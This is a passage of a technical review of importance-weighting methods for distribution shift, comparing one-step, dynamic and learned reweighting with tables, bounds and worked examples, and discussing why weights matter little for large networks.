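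In the earlier three-bin example, suppose m = 1 and the predictor does badly in the first bin.

| Bin | Training share | Test share | Expected loss | True ratio | One-step weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.95 |

The weight of the hard bin falls by more than half. J falls from 0.102 to 0.073 although the predictor and its test risk of 0.32 haven't changed. The weighted loss is now 0.23, so it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the test risk.

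The objective of Bickel and colleagues has the same property. When the samples are equally large and the weights are unrestricted, its solution satisfies g + Lg(1 + g) = w, where g is the weight at an input, L is the expected loss there and w is the true ratio. If L is 0.5, a true ratio of 5 gives a weight of 2.

Substituting the best g back into J shows what the one-step method minimises over predictors:

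R(f)² / ( 1 + E_tr[ L² ] / m² )

Of two predictors with the same test risk, this favours the one with larger losses on the training distribution. The preference hardly affects a well-specified model, but it can make a misspecified one slightly miss the predictor with the lowest test risk, even with unlimited data. In the two-point problem where the model must predict a constant between 0 and 10, m is 100 and the one-step method chooses about 5.3 instead of 5. The test error rises only from 25 to 25.1, because the losses are small compared with m.

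### The guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for the exact joint minimiser f̂. Suppose f and g are linear in their parameters with bounded norms, and the class for g contains the true ratio. Write R_UB for the test risk under the larger training loss and f* for the predictor that minimises it. Then

R(f̂) ≤ √2 R_UB(f*) + O( n^(−1/4) + n_te^(−1/4) )

The factor √2 comes from the inequality for (a + b)² and doesn't go away with more data. If the best achievable R_UB is 0.10, the guarantee never falls below 0.14. If the best achievable R_UB exceeds 0.71, the guarantee for the error rate is above 1 and so rules nothing out. Weighted training with the true weights doesn't have this factor.

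The fourth root appears because the theorem bounds R² with a remainder of order 1/√n, and the last step takes a square root. At that rate, halving the remainder in the final bound takes 16 times as much data. The rate is somewhat pessimistic when R_UB(f*) is well above zero, because the square root is nearly linear there and the final remainder eventually shrinks like 1/√n.

The constants are a bigger problem. One term in the bound on ½R² is

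10 M² G² √( log(1/δ) / 2 ) · ( 1/√n + 1/√n_te )

where M is the largest training loss and G the largest weight. With M = 1, G = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples from each distribution, this term is 6.1, while ½R² can never exceed 0.5. Each sample would need about 1.5 million examples to bring that term alone below 0.5.

The theorem also excludes unbounded weights, which the two-step theory of Liu and colleagues allows. If the mean squared weight is infinite, the ratio error is infinite for every bounded g, and J gives no information about the risk. The theorem doesn't cover the alternating algorithm either, which can stop at a point that is not the joint minimum. The bound is also invalid if p(y | x) changes between training and test, because the derivation starts by replacing the test risk with E_tr[wℓ].

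Even where the guarantee applies, it doesn't show that one step is better than two. Its proof compares the joint minimum with J_UB(f*, w) = R_UB(f*)², the value that weighted training reaches with the exact ratio. The evidence for the one-step method is therefore experimental.

### Regression and classification experiments

The toy problem reuses the input distributions from the weighted cross-validation experiment, N(1, 0.5²) and N(2, 0.25²), with noisy values of a sinc function as labels. Each of 100 trials used 150 labelled training points and 150 unlabelled test inputs. The table gives the mean squared test error under two ways of choosing kernel widths, for models trained with the squared loss. A perfect predictor would have an error of 0.01.

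| Method | Widths from median distances | Widths by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.1453 | 0.0517 |
| Flattened weights | 0.0198 | 0.0265 |
| Relative weights | 0.0162 | 0.0265 |
| One-step | 0.0131 | 0.0173 |

With median widths, the one-step method's excess error is half that of relative weights. The one-step method took 65 seconds when everything was tuned by cross-validation, while the others took 4 seconds or less. Reusing uLSIF's settings for g gave the same error in under a second.

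Joint learning probably does not explain this gain. The objective is quadratic in g, so for a given predictor and the same settings, the root-mean-square difference between the one-step and uLSIF weights is at most the weighted loss divided by m (before negative coefficients are set to zero). Here m is 1, the weighted loss of a good fit is close to 0.01, and the true weights have a root mean square of 3.9, so the two sets of weights are practically the same once the predictor fits well. But the baselines also had a parameter for how much to weaken their weights, which was chosen by importance-weighted cross-validation, a very noisy method at this sample size. The one-step method had no such parameter, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it on its own objective. They did not compare it with full-strength uLSIF weights tuned the same way.

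They also tested nine benchmark data sets, again over 100 trials. The next table shows each method's results with the better of two tuning procedures. Regression errors are relative to unweighted training with cross-validated widths, and classification errors are percentages.

| Data set | Unweighted | Flattened | Relative | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
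| Bike sharing | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Parkinson's | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Wine quality | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Australian | 31.6 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 25.6 |
| Breast | 22.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 16.6 |
| Diabetes | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 38.6 |
| Heart | 34.9 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| Sonar | 39.0 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 37.7 |

The one-step method has the lowest error in every row, though some margins are small and its error depends heavily on tuning. On the breast data, its error was 16.6% with uLSIF's settings but 22.5% with median widths, which is slightly worse than unweighted training.

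The two-step methods hardly improved on well-tuned unweighted training in the four regression sets, which have natural shifts such as a different age range or type of wine. The five classification sets have artificial shifts so strong that density ratios can't have helped much, because the training and test data overlap so little that every method mostly extrapolates. An example one standard deviation on the test side of the dividing line has a true weight of e^16, or about 9 million.

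### Image experiments

For the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues rotated pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and of Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) by random angles that were smaller on average in training than in testing. Both f and g were five-layer convolutional networks. They first trained g to tell training images from test images, then froze its two convolutional layers and alternated between training g for 5 passes over the data and f for 10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials, for the mildest and strongest shifts.

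| Images | Mean angle, training / test | Unweighted | Flattened | Relative | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 60° / 120° | 81.7 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Clothes | 45° / 135° | 60.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Characters | 60° / 120° | 77.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Characters | 45° / 135° | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

The one-step method's lead grows with the shift, possibly because both weighted baselines corrected too little for the stronger shift. They ran at a fixed half strength, with γ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, and relative weights with η = 0.5 can't exceed 2. The guarantee doesn't explain the results either. If an image reveals its angle, the mean squared weight is infinite at every shift level tested, and so is the bound.

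### Weights chosen on held-out data

*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) also lets the weights depend on the predictor, but evaluates them with an estimate of the test risk instead of a bound. It assumes that only the sizes of known groups change, so the true ratio is available. An inner step trains the predictor with the current group weights. An outer step then adjusts those weights to reduce the predictor's loss on held-out training examples, with each example's loss weighted by the true ratio.

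For a linear regression with d features and two groups whose average labels differ by Δ, they derive the best group share to train for. If the group makes up p_tr of the training set and p_te of the test set, it is approximately

p* = (p_te + ηp_tr) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / ( nΔ² p_tr(1 − p_tr) )

Here η measures how noisy the problem is. With nine features, σ = Δ = 1, and a group that grows from 10% to 50%, the best share is 0.46 for 1,000 training examples and 0.36 for 200. So a method whose weights differ from the true ratio isn't necessarily wrong.

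Holstege and colleagues applied this to five existing methods on three data sets, retraining only the last layer of a network. The measure they optimised improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of 15 cases. Most gains were below one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. On one data set, the benefit peaked when they used about a tenth of the data and shrank at a twentieth, probably because the held-out set had become too small to choose the weights reliably.

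### Label shift in one step

Under label shift, each class needs just one weight, and a classifier's predictions on test inputs contain information about it. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, use this to merge the two steps, and describe their method as the first to do so for label shift. If h_y(x) is the predicted probability of class y, the weight is

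ŵ(y) = mean of h_y(x′) over test inputs / training share of y

The network minimises

β · mean_tr[ ŵ(y) ℓ(h(x), y) ] + (1 − β) · mean_te[ uncertainty of h(x′) ]

where β lies between 0 and 1 and the uncertainty, for the log loss, is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. After a first round of training with equal weights, the algorithm alternates between recomputing ŵ and taking a gradient step on the network. The gradient includes the effect of the network's predictions on ŵ.

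The formula for ŵ is right if h gives the correct probabilities for the test distribution, which is what the method is trying to learn. In the spam example, a perfect classifier for the half-spam training set estimates that 46% of the new inbox is spam, when the true share is 10%. The first weight for spam is therefore 0.92 instead of 0.2. Retraining and recomputing move the weight towards 0.2, but slowly, because a single word is weak evidence. The entropy term can speed this up or push the weight past 0.2, since the term rewards confident predictions even for ambiguous emails.

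Fan and colleagues prove a risk bound that includes the distance between ŵ and the true weights and the loss on labelled test data. Neither can be computed from unlabelled inputs, so the objective drops the distance and replaces the test loss with the uncertainty. The objective therefore has no counterpart to the ratio error in J. The network can lower its weighted loss by predicting a difficult class less often, which lowers that class's weight, and no term in the objective directly penalises this.

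The experiments changed the class proportions of the training set. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for four of the most uneven training sets. The third column gives the best result from four two-step methods, and the fourth column gives the best result from the same methods after Fan and colleagues added the uncertainty term.

| Data set | Unweighted | Two-step | Two-step with uncertainty term | One-step |
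|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 76.2 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| USPS digits, 90% one digit | 15.6 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.0 | 39.1 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 16.3 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 6.5 |

The gain on USPS is far too large to come from the uncertainty term alone. On CIFAR-100, the one-step method did worse than unweighted training in all eight shift settings. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the 100 classes and the classifier's low accuracy, which make the weights hard to learn. Adding the uncertainty term improved the two-step methods in every case, so those versions are the safer choice when the initial classifier is poor.

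### Recent alternatives

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also raise the problem of errors in the weights but don't minimise a single objective. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) alternates between updating the weights and updating the classifier, with the weights held fixed during each classifier update. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero could minimise the weighted risk. In J, the ratio error prevents this.

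For label shift with continuous labels, *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) still estimates the ratio first and then runs a weighted regression. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) also works in stages, but uses the training labels to find the part of the input that matters for prediction and estimates the ratio for that part only. It proves that, with bounded weights and large samples, this gives a lower expected test risk whenever the irrelevant part of the input adds variance to the weighted training gradient. This holds even if the predictor is misspecified.

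*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies a way to make errors in the weights matter less. It adds a pilot regression f₀, a preliminary estimate of the mean label at each x. For the squared loss, one can write the objective as

mean_te[ (f₀ − f)² ] + mean_tr[ g · ( (y − f)² − (f₀ − f)² ) ]

If g is the true ratio, the two terms in (f₀ − f)² cancel on average and leave the test risk, however poor the pilot f₀ is. If f₀ is exact, errors in g no longer affect which f is best. When both are somewhat wrong, the effect on f depends on the product of their errors, so a moderately accurate pilot removes most of the error that bad weights cause. The pilot has to be accurate at training inputs where the weights are wrong, which are often those with the fewest training examples nearby.

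## Re-estimating the weights during deep network training

Kernel estimators of the density ratio measure similarity by distance, which works badly on images because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* that under joint shift the weight depends on both the image and its label, while a classifier takes only the image. Estimating the weights may therefore be no easier than classification, and if classification needs a deep network, weight estimation probably does too.

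Fang and colleagues see several obstacles to training a separate deep network to estimate the weights. Kernel mean matching has no model of the ratio that a network could replace. Other estimators must keep the average weight at 1, which is awkward when training uses small random batches. The most powerful networks are also designed for classification. Fang and colleagues instead use features from the classifier itself. The hidden layers of a trained classifier turn an image into a short list of numbers that reflect its content, and a simple estimator can compute the weights from these numbers.

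This creates a circular dependency. Estimating good weights requires good features, which come from a well-trained classifier, but training the classifier well under distribution shift requires good weights.

Static weighting avoids the circular dependency between weights and features by first training a network without weights. It then estimates the weights once from that network's features and uses them to train a second network. The features are biased, however, because the first network learned them from the training distribution rather than the test distribution. Dynamic importance weighting trains a single network and re-estimates the weights before every update, using the network's current features. Both methods are meant for joint shift, so they need a labelled sample from the test domain.

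### What a transformation preserves

Write z = π(x, y) for the transformed example. Fang and colleagues prove that if π is fixed, deterministic and invertible, then

p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y) = p_te(z) / p_tr(z)

As in the methods for distant distributions, the map's effect on the two densities cancels. "Fixed" means the network doesn't change while the weights are computed. "Deterministic" rules out dropout, which switches off random units during training.

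Invertibility is much harder to satisfy. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, while the last hidden layer in these experiments outputs 64. The map can be invertible only if the images that occur lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions and the network keeps distinct points on that surface distinct. Fang and colleagues argue that this requires a reasonably good classifier, which brings back the circular dependency. But good classifiers also tend to discard details that don't affect the label, such as the background, which makes the map non-invertible.

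If π gives several examples the same value z, the ratio at z is the average of their true weights:

p_te(z) / p_tr(z) = E_tr[ w(x, y) | z ]

This averaging can be harmless. When z contains the hidden features and the label, the loss of any predictor that puts a new last layer on those features depends only on z, so the averaged weights still give its exact test risk. However, they do not guarantee the right updates for the earlier layers, because those updates change the features.

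A second version of the method uses the loss itself, z = ℓ(f(x), y). This is a single number, so the map is clearly not invertible. A clear picture of a cat labelled "dog" can have the same loss as a blurred but correctly labelled dog. The loss-value version therefore gives up the theorem's premise, and with it the goal of recovering the true ratio. It only asks that, for the current network,

(1/n_v) Σ_j ℓ(f(x′_j), y′_j) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i w_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

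where the left side averages over the n_v labelled test-domain examples. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition. Fang and colleagues consider that an advantage, because such weights are easy to find and only have to last until the next update.

However, weights that give the right loss for the current network can still lead to an update in the wrong direction. Suppose 40% of the training labels are wrong, all the test labels are correct, and each example's loss is currently either 0.2 or 2.

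| Training examples | Share | Loss | True weight | Weight from losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, easy | 0.54 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Correct label, hard | 0.06 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |

Both sets of weights give an average loss of 0.38, which is the test risk. But with the weights computed from losses, hard examples with correct labels get 1.3% of the total weight instead of 10%, and examples with wrong labels get 8.7% instead of 0%.

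### One mini-batch in each version

Deep networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples and adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that batch. Dynamic weighting draws one batch from the training set and another from the labelled test-domain sample. With hidden features, one update works as follows.

1. Run both batches through the network and record the outputs of a hidden layer.
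2. Split both batches by label.
3. Within each class, use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the training features resemble the test-domain features.
4. Multiply the weights in each class by p_te(y) / p_tr(y), estimated from the class proportions.
5. Compute the weighted loss on the training batch and update the network, treating the weights as constants.

Splitting by class is necessary because features alone would give the right ratio only under covariate shift. The distance between "cat" and "dog" has no natural scale compared with distances between features, so it is hard to add the label to the features as an extra coordinate instead. But splitting a batch of 256 images from 100 classes leaves only two or three per class, and Fang and colleagues could not run this version on CIFAR-100.

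The version based on losses is shorter.

1. Run both batches through the network and compute the loss of every example.
2. Use kernel mean matching on these losses to find a weight for each training example.
3. Compute the weighted loss on the training batch and update the network, again treating the weights as constants.

Matching the losses does not require splitting the data by label, because the loss already depends on the label. This matching is stricter than the stated goal, since it compares the distributions of the losses as well as their averages.

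### Results with wrong labels

The main experiments used label noise. In one of them, Fang and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, chosen at random from the other nine classes (symmetric noise). The labelled sample contained 1,000 correctly labelled images that were also in the training set. The exact weights would be 1.67 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones, so perfect weighting would discard the mislabelled images and leave an effective sample size of 60% of the training set.

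Unweighted training reached a test accuracy of 69.6%, and training on the 1,000 correct images alone reached 45.6%. Kernel mean matching on the raw pixels reached only 44.3%. It may have put most of the weight on the 1,000 correct images, since each of them matches itself perfectly in the labelled sample. The table shows the average accuracy over five trials for the methods that use a network's features or losses.

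| How the weights are estimated | Hidden features | Loss values |
|---|---|---|
| Static: once, from an unweighted network | 65.6 | 76.4 |
| In every batch, from a fixed unweighted network | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| Dynamic: in every batch, from the network being trained | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| Dynamic, starting from a pretrained network | 78.8 | 80.1 |

Lu and colleagues describe static weighting as only slightly better than using no feature extractor. Here it was 21 to 32 points better, but with hidden features it was still worse than unweighted training.

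The two columns also suggest different reasons why dynamic weighting helps. With loss values, re-estimating the weights in every batch helped only when the losses came from the network being trained, which added about five points. This fits the explanation that features from an unweighted network are biased. With hidden features, nearly all of the gain came from re-estimating the weights in every batch, even though the features stayed fixed. Perhaps giving each image a new weight on each pass through the data averages out some of the estimation error.

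The benefit of dynamic weighting also varied between data sets. With the same noise on Fashion-MNIST, static weighting with loss values reached 88.7% and dynamic weighting 88.3%. On CIFAR-100, static weighting reached 47.4% and dynamic weighting 53.7%, compared with 46.3% for unweighted training.

### Results with changed class proportions

Another experiment tested label shift, where the true weights are known. The Fashion-MNIST training set had 4,000 images from each of eight classes, but only 40 bags and 40 ankle boots. All ten classes were equally common in the test set, so the true weights were 80.2 for the two rare classes and 0.802 for the others. The labelled sample had ten images per class. In a second setting, the rare classes had 20 training images each. The table gives the test accuracy of the loss-value version and of several baselines, again over five trials.

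| Training | 40 images per rare class | 20 images per rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample only | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Unweighted | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| Kernel mean matching on pixels | 83.5 | 80.3 |
| Dynamic weighting | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| True weights | 83.3 | 80.2 |

In the first setting, single-trial accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.8 points with no weights, dynamic weights and true weights, so the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Dynamic weights did no worse than true weights, but neither clearly beat training without weights. Accuracy in this setting therefore can't be used to tell good weights from bad ones, and the score of 84.0% is not evidence that dynamic weighting recovered the density ratio.

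The near-tie may be due to variance, because the true weights reduce the effective sample size from 32,080 to about 1,900, and 40 bags carry a tenth of the total weight. Weights may also have little effect on a network that can fit every training image. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Fang and colleagues also measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones. In the first setting, the mean absolute error was 0.45 for dynamic weighting and 1.10 for kernel mean matching on pixels, but giving every image a weight of 1 would produce an error of 0.40. The root-mean-square error, which emphasises the rare classes, was 3.2 for dynamic weighting, 10.2 for kernel matching and 4.0 for constant weights. Dynamic weighting was therefore more accurate than constant weights only by root-mean-square error. Small batches partly explain this. A batch of 256 images contains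 an average of 0.64 images from the two rare classes combined, so about half of the batches contain none, and no choice of weights can make up for their absence.

### The accelerated version

The original method solves a complete kernel matching problem for every batch, usually on the CPU, while the network trains on a GPU. The solution is out of date as soon as the network changes. Fang and colleagues' accelerated version of May 2026 replaces the complete solution with a projected gradient descent update, which requires less computation. The algorithm stores a weight for every training example, initially 1. For each batch, it retrieves the examples' weights and takes a gradient step that reduces the mismatch between the weighted training losses and the losses in the labelled sample. It then moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, such as being non-negative and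 averaging about 1, uses them to update the network, and stores them for next time. A single gradient step per batch was enough in the experiments.

The mismatch can now be measured with any of several divergences. Fang and colleagues tried the kernel distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from KLIEP, the squared error from LSIF and the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and the algorithm estimates it with an auxiliary network. For the Kullback–Leibler and squared-error variants, the weight is a sum of Gaussian functions of the loss, and the gradient steps adjust the sum's coefficients.

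On Fashion-MNIST with half of the classes cut to a fiftieth of the size of the others, the kernel variant reduced the time per pass through the data from 23.0 to 6.8 seconds. Its accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 78.1% for the original method. The comparison did not include unweighted training, so it does not show whether either method helped with the shift.

The difference in speed is much larger on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An epoch took 747 seconds without weights, about 980 with the accelerated method and 20,499 with the original one. At those speeds, the full 300 epochs would take 2.6, 3.4 and 71 days. Part of the saving comes from fixing an inefficiency in the original code, which set up its loader for the labelled sample again at every step. That fix alone cut the processor time for ten steps from 75.9 to 22.9 seconds. Moving to gradient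 steps on the graphics processor then cut it to 3.4 seconds.

With 40% symmetric noise on ImageNet and 20,000 correctly labelled images, the Kullback–Leibler variant reached 65.9%, compared with 57.7% for unweighted training and 11.6% for training on the correctly labelled images alone. The other three variants reached between 63.3% and 64.7%.

The accelerated method can also work with very few labelled images. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, shrinking the labelled sample from 1,000 images to ten reduced the accuracy of the Kullback–Leibler variant only from 87.1% to 86.1%, while the accuracy of the original method fell from 85.4% to 61.0%. Ten images are probably sufficient here because their losses are mostly low, so the algorithm learns to favour training examples with low losses, which tend to have correct labels. Ten images can't describe the joint distribution of photographs and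 labels, however, and other shifts may require much more information.

Fang and colleagues prove that the accelerated algorithm converges. After S epochs, the expected squared norm of the weighted training objective's gradient is at most a constant divided by √S. The theorem does not bound the test risk. It assumes that changes in the weights are small compared with the network's own gradient, but the proof does not require the weights to approach the density ratio, so the result would also hold for weights that hardly moved from their initial value of 1.

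*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* applies its alternating updates to data without individual labels. The training data are two batches with known, different class proportions. For example, suppose 80% of the emails in one batch are spam and 30% in the other. If the loss is computed as though every email were spam, then 1.4 times the first batch's average loss minus 0.4 times the second's estimates the average loss on real spam. The same subtraction works for weighted losses, and two small batches from the test distribution replace the labelled sample.

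### Choosing weights by their effect on the labelled sample

Learning-to-reweight methods use the same data but do not estimate a ratio. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, define the best weights as those that produce the network with the lowest loss on the labelled sample. Finding them exactly would take a full training run for every candidate set of weights, so the method looks only one step ahead. For each example in a training batch, it calculates how much a small update on that example would reduce the loss on the labelled sample. To first order, this is proportional to

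u_i = ∇L_v · ∇ℓ_i

where ∇L_v is the gradient of the average loss on the labelled sample and ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the training example's loss. Negative values become zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1. If three examples have u = 3, 1 and −2, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The network then takes its real step with these weights. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

These weights can differ greatly from the density ratio. An example that the network already predicts well has a gradient close to zero, so it gets almost no weight, however common such examples are in the test distribution. Fang and colleagues object that the method has no true weights to estimate and still minimises the loss on a very small sample, which it may overfit. The method's convergence theorem also concerns the loss on that sample. But in an experiment by Ren and colleagues, using only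 15 correctly labelled images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. They conclude that the labelled sample acts more like a regulariser than a source of training data.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie et al., 2019) replaces the separate weights with a function of the loss. Earlier methods used hand-chosen functions, which conflicted. Methods for rare classes gave more weight to examples with high losses, which often belong to those classes, while methods for noisy labels gave such examples less weight, because their labels are often wrong. Meta-Weight-Net learns the function with a small network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. In each batch, the classifier takes a trial step, the small network adjusts to reduce the loss on the labelled sample after that step, and the classifier then takes its real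 step with the new weights. The learned function rose with the loss when classes were imbalanced and fell when labels were noisy. But like dynamic weighting with loss values, it can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a hard one with the same loss.

Ren and colleagues also tested random weights as a control. For every batch, they drew each weight from a normal distribution and set negative values to zero, so about half of the examples had no influence on the update. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, unweighted training reached 68.0% accuracy, random weights 86.1% and learned weights 86.9%. Random weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, but Ren and colleagues suggest that they act as a strong regulariser, which would make it harder for the network to memorise the errors.

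Random weights were much less effective when 40% of the labels changed to a single "background" class, which also shifts the class proportions. They reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for learned weights. A simpler method, which stopped unweighted training early and then fine-tuned on the 100 correctly labelled images, reached 85.2%.

Fang and colleagues included random weights in their 2026 comparison, which used a different network for CIFAR than the 2020 experiments. In pair noise, every mislabelled example of a class gets the label of the same other class. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

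| Weights | Fashion-MNIST, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 30% pair | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 62.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 38.7 |
| Random | 73.5 | 88.1 | 82.7 | 53.6 |
| Learning to reweight | 84.9 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 56.1 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 85.7 | 79.3 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| Dynamic | 89.6 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 61.4 |
| Accelerated, Kullback–Leibler | 89.2 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 63.4 |

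On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, dynamic weighting gained 22 points over unweighted training, but random weights gained 20. With pair noise, dynamic weighting did no better than random weights. Its advantage over random weights was larger on CIFAR-100, at 8 points, and on Fashion-MNIST, at 16. The ImageNet experiment had no random-weight baseline, so some of its 8-point gain over unweighted training may also come from regularisation.

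## Whether weights change what a large network learns

In the experiment with rare bags and ankle boots, even the true weights did not clearly beat unweighted training. This is expected of any network large enough to bring the loss on every training example to zero. A sum of non-negative losses with positive weights is zero only if every loss is zero, so the weighted and unweighted objectives have exactly the same minimisers. In a model too small to fit every example, the weights influence where the errors fall.

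However, many different networks fit the same training set, and their outputs can differ on every other input. The argument therefore also requires that the optimiser reaches the same network whatever the weights are, and that training continues until the fit is nearly perfect.

### Cats against dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs from CIFAR-10. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the share of test pictures that a network labelled "dog" depended strongly on the weights. This effect faded, and by the end of training the share had no clear relation to the weights.

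The networks also tended to agree about individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random seeds. This comparison makes agreement between weightings look somewhat higher, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation.

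The weights arguably should not matter here, because a clear picture of a cat shows a cat however common dogs are. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the labels in each class. A picture of a cat then has the label "dog" with probability 0.05, so if dogs have more than 19 times the weight of cats, "dog" is the better answer for every picture. The networks fitted the wrong labels along with the rest, and the weights still had little effect.

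The effect of the weights faded slowly. People typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase-detection task the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore make a difference in training runs of ordinary length.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect of the weights. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, for reasons that remain unclear. Dropout did not preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton considered the L2 penalty an odd remedy, because the strength of the correction then depends on a coefficient unrelated to the test distribution. Discarding some of the examples from one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo that change.

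Vo (2025) found similar results in a smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. With weights of up to 128:1, the predictions converged by about epoch 230 of 500. When the training classes were imbalanced by up to 16:1, weighting did not help, even with an L2 penalty. Vo also tested covariate shift, but every method scored about 50% on a two-class problem, so that test provides little evidence about the effect of weights.

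### A proof for linear models

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that the weights cannot affect the end point for a linear model f(x) = θ · x with more parameters than training examples. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

−η Σ q_i (θ · x_i − y_i) x_i

where η is the step size and q_i is the weight of example i. Whatever the weights, this is a combination of the training inputs, so θ always differs from its starting value by some combination of those inputs.

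Only one such θ can fit all the labels. If two did, their difference v would be a combination of the inputs. Both would give the same prediction for every training example, so v · x_i would be zero for every i. Then v would be orthogonal to itself and therefore zero. If the inputs are linearly independent, a fitting θ also exists. So if training drives the loss to zero, it must end at that θ.

For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with labels 1 and −1, and start from θ = 0. The parameters always have the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, which gives a = 1 and b = −1, so training ends at (1, −1, 0) for any positive weights. Starting from (0, 0, 3) instead leads to a different solution, (0, −2, 1), again for any positive weights.

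The weights do affect the path that training takes. If the first example has weight 0.9 and the second 0.1, the first step from zero leads to η(0.9, −0.1, 0.8). Swapping the weights leads to η(0.1, −0.9, −0.8). The two models initially make predictions of opposite sign for the new input (0, 0, 1), but both predictions eventually return to zero.

The proof does not assume constant weights, so it covers methods that keep raising the weight of groups with high losses, provided the training loss still reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues show that the loss does reach zero if the step size is small and every weight converges to a positive value.

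They extend the result to very wide networks, whose outputs stay close to those of a linear model throughout training. At any test input, the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks eventually differ by at most a constant times width^(−1/4), so halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, squared loss and a particular initialisation. It may not describe practical networks well, because their internal features often change during training, while those of very wide networks in this setting hardly change.

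With an L2 penalty, the importance weights affect the trained network's predictions, but only to the extent that the penalty worsens the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the penalised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised, unweighted training by at most order √ε, apart from the error due to finite width. In the two-example problem with weights 0.9 and 0.1, adding the penalty (0.1/2)‖θ‖² to half the weighted squared error changes the prediction at (0, 0, 1) from 0 to 0.17, but the model then predicts 0.92 and −0.42 for the training examples instead of 1 and −1. With a coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the fit is nearly perfect and the prediction at (0, 0, 1) is only 0.003.

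### Cross-entropy and margins

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs larger. The relevant quantity is the margin, the output in favour of the correct class. For large margins m, the loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

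So a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which matters less and less as the margins grow.

Consider a classifier ax + b with one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1. With the loss exp(−m), where m is the margin, and weights of 256 and 1, gradient descent makes the first margin about 5.5 larger than the second. The boundary between the classes is at −0.28 instead of 0 when the margins average 10, and at −0.14 when they average 20. But margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching an average of 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10.

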